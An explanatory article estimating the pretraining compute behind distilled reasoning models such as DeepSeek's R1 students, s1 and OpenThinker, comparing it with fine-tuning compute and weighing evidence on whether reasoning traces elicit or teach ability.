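# How much pretraining compute distilled reasoning models depend on

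## How a distilled reasoning model is made

Reasoning distillation trains a language model (the student) to work through problems step by step by imitating the written working of a stronger model (the teacher). The teacher answers a large set of questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before each answer. The student then trains on the questions, traces and answers until it produces similar traces. The method needs only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what a model writes, are secret.

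The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method widely known in January 2025, when it released six small students alongside its reasoning model R1. Teaching a student this way can take hours or even minutes, but its developers have usually already trained it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). That earlier training takes far more computation than the distillation step, so how far the finished model depends on it matters for proposals to cap training runs and computing facilities.

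Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers, used to train a model. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a building full of chips. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, has a top speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training. Real training runs reach only a share of that speed, called their utilisation. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 41% for a model with 32 billion parameters (32B). At that rate, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day. A limit on FLOP/s slows a facility down but, unlike a limit on FLOP, doesn't cap the total it can reach if it runs for long enough.

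Three mathematics tests recur in the experiments. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty from the larger MATH benchmark. AIME 2024, the hardest of the three, consists of the 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between AIME scores mean little.

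### From random parameters to a base model

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of DeepSeek's student models, began as about seven billion random numbers, which produce gibberish. The Chinese company Alibaba trained these numbers to make Qwen2.5-7B, and the student was later developed from that model.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then nudges the parameters in the direction that would have made that token more likely. For a text of tokens x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>T</sub>, the quantity to minimise is

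$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Text goes in, and a base model comes out. A base model can continue almost any document plausibly, and it has picked up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of mathematics along the way, but it has no settled habit of answering questions. Given an exam problem, it may go on to write a solution or simply another problem.

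*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) describes a pretraining set of 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation. For a 7B model, that is roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter. About 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed training budget, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Developers go far past that ratio because a small, heavily trained model is cheap to run.

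The Qwen Team used earlier Qwen models to score and filter its pretraining documents. It also cut back e-commerce and social media pages and gave more weight to science and technology. It used two of its older 72B models, one specialized in mathematics, to write synthetic text on mathematics, code and general knowledge. So even the "pretraining only" version of this student had learned from the output of larger models.

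Many developers now add a second stage, mid-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a bridge between pretraining and post-training (everything that happens once the base model is finished). The model still learns to predict the next token, but from selected mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and long documents, mixed with enough general material to keep it from losing what it knew. The survey notes that developers use the term loosely, some for adding languages and longer documents, others for the final phase of training, in which the parameter updates shrink.

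Our 7B student went through a large stage of this kind. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe training the Qwen2.5 base models further on a corpus of more than a trillion tokens of mathematical web pages, books, code, exam questions and synthetic problems. They call this continued pretraining, which Tu and colleagues would distinguish from mid-training, but the label doesn't affect the compute count. The Qwen Team had also used mathematical data from the same project in general pretraining, so the student was trained on some of it twice.

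Before any training on DeepSeek's traces, the resulting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 91.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 55.4 on MATH. The general Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 79.9 and 45.9 when Ettinger and colleagues tested it, though the test conditions may have differed.

Mid-training can have a large effect. *Closing the Loop* (2026) pretrained a much smaller model, which passes text repeatedly through the same layers, from random parameters on 210 billion tokens, then mid-trained it on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. Its GSM8K score rose from 35.3 before mid-training to 83.3 after. Part of the gain may come from a change in test format, since the first test used a plain format with five worked examples in the prompt and the second used a chat format with none. The mid-training data also consisted of instructions and responses, with only the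 responses counting towards the objective. This is effectively supervised fine-tuning on a larger scale, so it is hard to say where the base model ends and post-training begins.

### Fine-tuning on the teacher's traces

In supervised fine-tuning, the student trains on example answers. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the objective as

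$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right], \qquad y = [r; a]$$

Here x is the question, y the target text, and π<sub>θ</sub> the probability that the student, with parameters θ, gives to each token. The target consists of the trace r followed by the final answer a. The formula is the same as in pretraining, except that the student learns to predict only the tokens of the target, with the question as context. The compute per token is therefore about the same as in pretraining, and fine-tuning takes little compute because it uses so few tokens.

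*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a dataset of 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. Mathematics accounts for 395,285 of the samples and code for 211,129. About 600,000 are reasoning samples. To make them, DeepSeek gave each question to an intermediate version of R1 several times, kept only the correct responses, and removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. The other 200,000 or so cover tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. They come partly from data that DeepSeek had already used for an older model, so the teacher was, strictly speaking, a small family of DeepSeek models.

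The team trained each student on this set two or three times, with sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, and then stopped training. It did not use reinforcement learning, the method that had produced R1, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The six students scored as follows.

| Student size | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 |
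| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 |

R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8 and 97.3. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main general models of 2024, scored 9.3 and 74.6, so even the 1.5B student beat it at competition mathematics. That advantage didn't extend to GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, where the student scored 33.8 and GPT-4o scored 49.9.

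A student's performance depends on which model it starts from as well as on its size. The 70B student, built on a model from Meta's Llama 3 family, is more than twice as large as the 32B Qwen student but does no better on AIME.

Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 47.0 on AIME, while the distilled version of the same base model scored 72.6. For a small model, distillation took less compute and gave better results, provided that the teacher already existed.

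### From a thousand traces to a million

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a 32B Qwen2.5 model on only 1,000 reasoning traces. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted items and questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then selected 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour).

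The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 and its MATH-500 score from 84.0 to 92.6. The researchers then kept the model working by appending the word "Wait" when it tried to finish an answer, which raised its AIME score to 56.7. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and gave an AIME score of 53.3, but the difference from 50.0 is well within the noise of a 30-problem test. Only about 54% of the answers in the 1,000 chosen examples were correct.

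In the s1 experiment, a model did well at competition mathematics after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, half of them wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesise that pretraining on trillions of tokens had exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates" an ability it already had. Yu and colleagues attribute more to fine-tuning and write that long traces make a model internalise how problems are really solved. The s1 experiment does not settle this because it did not vary the pretraining.

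The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, also benefited from earlier post-training. Before it was trained on the thousand traces, the Qwen Team had fine-tuned it on over a million examples, including step-by-step mathematics, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, most with 31,600 examples each, and then scaled the best recipe to 1.2 million examples. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the final teacher was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The student's score rose from 15.0 to 69.0 on AIME 2024 and from 70.8 to 90.0 on MATH-500. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek's 7B student scored 51.3 on AIME 2024, slightly below the figure DeepSeek reports.

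Some of the findings are counterintuitive. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though it scored lower on the target tests. Filtering out wrong answers brought no significant gain, which is consistent with the s1 result. Asking the teacher the same question many times was an effective way to enlarge the dataset.

This 7B student's performance depended heavily on the number of training examples. The project's first dataset, with 17,000 examples, produced a model that scored 14.3 on AIME, no better than the student before fine-tuning. With 114,000 examples the score was 29.3, and with a million it was 60.7. The recipes also improved along the way, so the gains were not all due to dataset size. But Muennighoff and colleagues list a 32B model from the same makers, also fine-tuned on 17,000 examples, at 63.3, most of the way to R1's score. The same number of examples helped the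 larger student more because it had already learned more in pretraining.

### What the price leaves out

At $2 per H100-hour, the rental price that Ettinger and colleagues assume, the s1 fine-tuning run cost about $14. Guo and colleagues put the cost of R1 at $294,000, which covers reinforcement learning for R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero, and creating the fine-tuning data. Neither figure includes pretraining. The R1 figure leaves out the cost of R1's base model, the fine-tuning of the six student models, and everything Alibaba and Meta spent on the models those students started from.

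Olmo 3 is an exception, because the Allen Institute for AI and its partners trained it from random parameters and published the timetable. The 32B reasoning version took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100s and cost roughly $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went into the base model, which was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on data that already included reasoning traces, then trained on long documents. All post-training, including failed and repeated runs, took the other nine days. A single fine-tuning run on reasoning traces used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, about 1% of the GPU-hours of the initial pretraining.

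The imbalance is even greater for DeepSeek's 7B student. Three passes through the 800,000 samples come to about 13 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the roughly 19 trillion used in the two earlier stages. The published compute for distillation covers only this last stage and leaves out the training of the base model.

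## How much compute the usual base models took

Developers seldom publish the total FLOP of a pretraining run. They do usually publish the size of the model and the number of training tokens, and a simple rule turns those two numbers into an estimate:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used the rule to compare models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The rule also works for fine-tuning.

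### Where the six comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. Running a token through a model with N parameters, called a forward pass, therefore takes about 2N operations. A finished model needs only the forward pass to read or write text, so using it takes about a third of the roughly 6N operations per token that training takes.

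Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the prediction error, L. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, sets out the two multiplications this takes in each layer:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right)^{\top} x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\, W$$

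In the backward pass, the first calculation for each layer gives the correction for the layer's own parameters, and the second gives the error signal used to correct the layer below. Each takes another 2n operations per token for a layer with n parameters. For a model with N parameters, the backward pass therefore takes 4N operations per token, and the forward and backward passes together take 6N.

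For Qwen2.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, the sum is

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 7.6 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A single H100 at 41% utilisation would need about 59 years to do this much arithmetic.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule leaves out part of the cost of attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each token with the ones before it. That cost grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues give a fuller formula for the forward pass:

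$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\, n_{\text{layer}}\, n_{\text{ctx}}\, d_{\text{model}}$$

The new term is the product of the number of layers, the number of tokens in the text, and the width of the model, which is how many numbers represent each token. It was ignored because the models were much wider than a twelfth of the text length in tokens.

Most pretraining still meets that condition. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and a width of 3,584, and according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* it trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens until the final stage, which used 32,768. The attention term adds about 6% to the estimate at 4,096 tokens and nearly 50% at 32,768. Because reasoning traces are long, the rule underestimates fine-tuning compute by a larger percentage than pretraining compute.

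Embeddings cause a smaller error. A model converts each incoming token into numbers by looking it up in a table, which takes almost no arithmetic even though the table may hold hundreds of millions of parameters. Producing the next token, however, takes a full multiplication by a matrix of the same size. The Qwen2.5 models up to 3B use one table for both jobs, so counting it once is correct. The larger models have two separate tables, and the 7B model's input table holds roughly half a billion parameters that add almost no compute.

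*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from their parameter counts, while a later study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model included them. The choice matters mainly for tiny models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that leaving out embeddings removed 94% of the parameters of a model with 5 million, but only 8% for one with 900 million.

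For mixture-of-experts models, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process each token, because only these count towards training compute. The layers of these models contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, has 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Can LLMs Assist Computer Education?* (2025). The active parameters give 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while using all 671 billion would give a figure 18 times too high.

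The chips may also do more arithmetic than the rule counts. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the total from 6ND to 8ND. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) excludes this repetition and calls the resulting count "Algorithmic FLOPs". A legal limit on training compute would have to specify whether repeated calculations count.

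### A check against training time

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes a second way to estimate compute, which is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the training time. This estimate doesn't depend on N or D.

Olmo 3's published details are enough to try both methods. The rule gives 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens. The hardware method, with 1,024 H100s running for about 47 days at 41% utilisation, gives 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 60% more. Some of the difference is real extra training, because the 47 days also cover mid-training and the stage on long documents. Attention computation and interruptions to the run probably explain some of the rest. An error of this size hardly matters when one stage of training is a thousand times larger than another, but it could put a model on the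 wrong side of a legal threshold.

### Estimates for common base models

The table applies the rule to the models that most published distillation experiments start from, and to a few others for comparison. It uses the rounded sizes in the models' names, except for DeepSeek-V3, where it uses active parameters.

| Base model | Parameters counted | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
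| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32B | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14B | 18 trillion | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37B active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
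| Qwen2.5-32B | 32B | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The token counts are less certain than the parameter counts. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives a single figure, 18 trillion tokens, for the whole family, and the table is based on the assumption that every size trained on all of them. The 15 trillion figure for Llama is also rounded, and *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) repeats it for the 8B model.

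Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. Olmo 3 and Qwen3-32B have the same number of parameters, but the Qwen model took more than six times as much compute because it trained on far more text. Alibaba doubled its training set between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which doubled the compute used to train a model of a given size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Llama 3.1 8B took less compute than that limit, while Qwen3-8B took more.

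The base model of DeepSeek's 32B student, Qwen2.5-32B, also took slightly more pretraining compute than the teacher's base model, DeepSeek-V3 (about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP against 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>). The 70B student's base took nearly twice as much as the teacher's. These students are "small" only in that they take less space to store and, in the 32B case, slightly less compute to run.

DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B students started from Qwen2.5-Math models, which had been trained on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics after their earlier pretraining. Assuming one trillion tokens, this extra stage took 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for the 1.5B model and 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> for the 7B model, raising their totals to at least 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 8.0 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The stage added about 6% to the compute of the earlier pretraining, but used far more compute than the distillation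 that followed.

### The fine-tuning side

*DeepSeek-R1* gives enough detail to calculate the compute for its students directly. The 800,000 or so samples contain 4.3 billion tokens. Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the samples but 92% of the tokens, because their traces are so much longer than the answers to general questions. Two or three passes through the set come to between 8.6 and 12.9 billion tokens. For the 7B student:

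$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (12.9 \times 10^{9}) \approx 5.4 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That figure is for three passes, and two would take 3.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The base model therefore took between 1,500 and 2,200 times as much compute as the distillation. A student is the same size as its base, so N cancels and the ratio depends only on the number of tokens in each stage. The ratio is about the same for the 1.5B student.

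For s1, chip time gives a quicker estimate. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples for five passes, in 315 steps of 16 examples each. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would come to about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP at 41% utilisation. At the chips' peak speed, which no real run reaches, the total would still be only 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B took roughly 340,000 times as much compute as the 41% estimate.

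Chip time is a rough measure for such a short job. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce s1.1, a later version of the model trained on traces from R1. The run took 1.66 hours on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 13 GPU-hours instead of seven, even though these chips are newer and faster. The paper attributes the longer running time to the smaller number of chips and to differences in hardware and software.

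The OpenThoughts models are at the other end of the range. The page for *OpenThinker 7B*, an early model in the series, lists 32 H100s running for 20 hours. At 41% utilisation, this is 9.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, roughly twice what DeepSeek used for its 7B student. The final model, OpenThinker3-7B, was trained on five passes over 1.2 million examples. This took 25,000 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip with less than a third of the H100's speed.

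Two estimates of OpenThinker3-7B's fine-tuning compute differ widely. If its traces were as long as DeepSeek's in the same subjects, it trained on about 38 billion tokens, which comes to 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The chip time at 41% utilisation gives 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but this would require about 46,000 tokens per example, more than the model could write in its own tests. Utilisation must therefore have been below 41%, as is common in fine-tuning. The first estimate is probably too low, because the project chose mathematics and science questions that drew long answers, so its traces were probably longer than DeepSeek's. The true figure is likely between the two.

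| Fine-tuned model | Base-model compute (FLOP) | Fine-tuning compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 1,000 examples | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 340,000 |
| s1, all 59,000 examples | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 6,000 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 8.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.6–5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1,500–2,200 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 7.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 800 |
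| OpenThinker3-7B | 7.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.6–12 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 65–480 |

The s1 and OpenThinker-7B rows assume 41% utilisation and so probably overstate the fine-tuning compute. More realistic values would make those ratios larger.

The ratio varies by a factor of several thousand, almost entirely because the amount of fine-tuning varies. There is no typical value, and the s1 figure is an extreme. Other developers' datasets are closer in size to DeepSeek's than to s1's. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, a version of the OpenThoughts paper, describes 7B and 8B student models, including some trained on 350,000, 1 million and 1.4 million examples.

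Some developers now fine-tune on much more data. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes fine-tuning on 120 billion tokens of long reasoning traces. The resulting model reasoned well but followed instructions poorly, and training on a further 80 billion tokens of general data largely fixed this. Together, the two stages use about 15 times as many tokens as three passes through DeepSeek's set. For a 7B model they would take 8.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is no longer negligible but still only about 1% of the compute used to pretrain Qwen2.5-7B on 18 trillion tokens.

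### Compute that the totals omit

Each of these figures covers a single successful run, and developers do many others first. To find good settings, the Qwen Team trained test models with up to 14 billion parameters on up to 600 billion tokens. If the largest test model was trained on the largest test dataset, that run took 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about 7% of the compute for Qwen2.5-7B. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* doesn't list the individual runs, so their total compute can't be calculated.

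The missing experiments matter more for fine-tuning. The 1,000 or more OpenThoughts experiments processed about 32 million examples in total, roughly 26 times as many as the final dataset contains. If their traces were as long as DeepSeek's, the experiments would have taken about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 5% of the base model's pretraining compute. A developer who copies the published recipe can avoid nearly all of this compute.

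Generating the traces takes compute as well. A model with R1's 37 billion active parameters performs about 7.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations for each token it generates. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens in DeepSeek's dataset would take 3.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, almost as much as training the 7B student on them twice. DeepSeek probably used more, because it also generated answers that it discarded. But all six students used the same traces, so the compute per student was lower.

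For OpenThinker3-7B, the teacher took 22,000 H100-hours to generate the answers, nearly three times the chip capacity of the 25,000 A100-hours spent on training. Generating the answers probably took fewer FLOP than training, because the student trained on each answer five times, with a compute-heavy backward pass each time. Models use chips inefficiently when they generate one token at a time, so chip capacity and FLOP can rank the same jobs differently.

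Preparing the pretraining data may have taken more compute. Older Qwen models scored the documents, which requires only a forward pass. A 7B model that processed each of the final 18 trillion tokens once would use 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a third of the compute for pretraining Qwen2.5-7B, not counting the documents it rejected. That would be less than 2% of the compute for all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, which together took about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. These figures only indicate the scale, because the technical report does not give the size of the models that did the scoring.

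The 72B models that generated some of Qwen2.5's pretraining data needed about 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, more than three times the 4.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> needed to train a 7B model on that token. A trillion tokens of such text would add 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but the Qwen2.5 report doesn't disclose how much text the models generated.

The older models also took compute to train. Training a 72B model on the Qwen2 generation's 7 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the compute for Qwen2.5-7B itself. A developer can avoid this step by downloading an existing model, but one starting with no models would have to use a similar amount of compute or do without the filtering and synthetic text.

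## What the base model must already contain

Pretraining usually takes hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as distillation, but that ratio doesn't show how much of the pretraining a student needs. That depends on what fine-tuning on traces does. The elicitation account holds that it draws out ability the base model already has, so that pretraining supplies the mathematics and the traces show the model how to use it at length. The teaching account holds that the traces give the student methods and facts it lacked. More or better traces could replace some of the pretraining only if the teaching account is at least partly right.

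If reasoning traces only elicit mathematical ability the base model already has, a weak base model should gain little from traces that greatly improve a strong one, and mistakes in the traces should do little harm. If the traces teach the model mathematics it didn't know, its accuracy should fall when they contain mistakes and rise when they cover a wide variety of problems.

### The same traces on two base models

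Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for elicitation in *LIMO* (short for "less is more"). They hypothesize that a model needs only a few well-chosen demonstrations to reason about a subject that its pretraining covered thoroughly. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 examples raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.5 to 57.1 and its MATH-500 score from 79.4 to 94.8.

A revised version with 800 examples reached 63.3 and 95.6. Training made 15 passes over traces of at most 16,384 tokens, so it took at most about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP by the 6ND rule. Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B took roughly 90,000 times as much compute.

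To test the role of pretraining, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a second model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. This model is two generations older than the first but has the same architecture and number of parameters. It scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 and 60.4 on MATH-500, while the newer model scored 57.1 and 94.8. Even after fine-tuning, the older model scored lower than the newer one had before fine-tuning.

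This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the teaching account. If training on 817 traces were enough to teach a model competition mathematics, Qwen1.5 should have learned it too. Ye and colleagues credit Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. But the two models also differ in other ways, and the test can't isolate the effect of the data.

The most obvious difference between the two base models is the quantity of pretraining text. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives 3 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5, while Qwen2.5 had 18 trillion. If Qwen1.5-32B trained on all 3 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a sixth of the figure for Qwen2.5-32B. The mix of text also changed. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5 pretraining set included data from Alibaba's specialized mathematics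 and coding projects. Because the newer model had both more text and better text, nobody can tell from this experiment what 3 trillion tokens of the better text would have achieved.

Both students were also chat models with different post-training. The traces may have suited one student more than the other, because Ye and colleagues drew candidate solutions for the 817 examples from several models, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself and a distilled DeepSeek model built on Qwen2.5-32B. Text that resembles a model's own output is probably easier for it to imitate.

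### Benchmark problems in the pretraining data

Qwen2.5 may also have seen some of the test problems. Such benchmark contamination would inflate its scores and widen the gap between the two models.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving models the first part of a benchmark problem and letting them continue. A model that reproduces the rest word for word has probably seen the problem before. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

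| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

AIME 2025 took place after Qwen2.5's release, so we would expect the zeros in the last column if the models had memorized the older problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each question.

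*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) found that a looser version of the completion test, which accepts near matches, flags many problems because only a few predictable words remain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it flagged 31.5% of MATH-500 problems when eight or fewer words were left, but 5.5% when at least 25 were left. After Anand discounted problems that models from other families could also roughly complete, 11.4% of MATH-500 still looked memorized for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while no model outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family exceeded 1.6%. Exact matching at the 60% mark, the method used in the table, raised no false alarms on 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. The contamination is therefore real, but its extent depends on the model and the scoring.

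The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek's 7B student started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the most contaminated model in the table, yet Anand found almost no memorized text in the student. Fine-tuning may have removed the ability to recite the problems without removing the advantage of having seen them. The high MATH-500 scores of DeepSeek's two smallest students therefore deserve some suspicion, even if this test finds little memorized text in them.

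Neither study tested a 32B model or Qwen1.5, so the effect of contamination on the LIMO comparison is uncertain. Contamination probably widened the gap between the two base models, especially on MATH-500, but it can't be the whole explanation. The project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), lists a score of 44.6 on AIME 2025 for the 817-example model. That is 12.5 points below its AIME 2024 score, or about four problems out of 30, and the later contest may have been harder. Anand points out that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest, but a model that had only memorized old answers would score far below 44.6.

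Contamination can also be mistaken for elicitation. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score still rose. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve answers it remembered. Better evidence for elicitation has to come from experiments that change the traces' content.

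### Flawed traces and familiar problems

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this directly in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had a small Qwen3 model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They sorted the 48,000 solutions by whether the final answer was right (22,222) or wrong (25,778), and fine-tuned separate copies of each student on the two sets. The table gives average scores over five mathematics benchmarks with the standard training objective.

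| Student | Before | After correct traces | After flawed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these students and two training objectives, training on flawed traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the improvement that training on correct traces did. The variety of problems also mattered little, since 500 problems with many solutions each worked as well as 16,000 with a few each when the total number of traces was roughly the same.

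Yu, Liang and colleagues also built training sets from problems that the student already got right in at least seven of eight attempts. There were 444 such problems for an 8B student and 643 for a 14B one. Training on solutions to these problems improved the students nearly as much as training on the 3,000 random problems.

These results favor elicitation because the students could learn so little mathematics from the traces. A student can't learn the right answer to a problem from a wrong solution, and it has no new answer to learn from a problem it can already solve. The students trained on wrong answers improved even on the problems they had trained on, where memorizing the content would have meant memorizing the errors. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on those problems, compared with 23.3 when trained on correct traces.

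The scores for repeated attempts also suggest that fine-tuning mostly made Qwen3-4B-Base more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Before any fine-tuning, the model solved 62.8% of the benchmark problems at least once in 16 tries. Fine-tuning on correct traces raised that figure by only about 7 points, to 69.6%, but raised the average score on a single try by 24 points.

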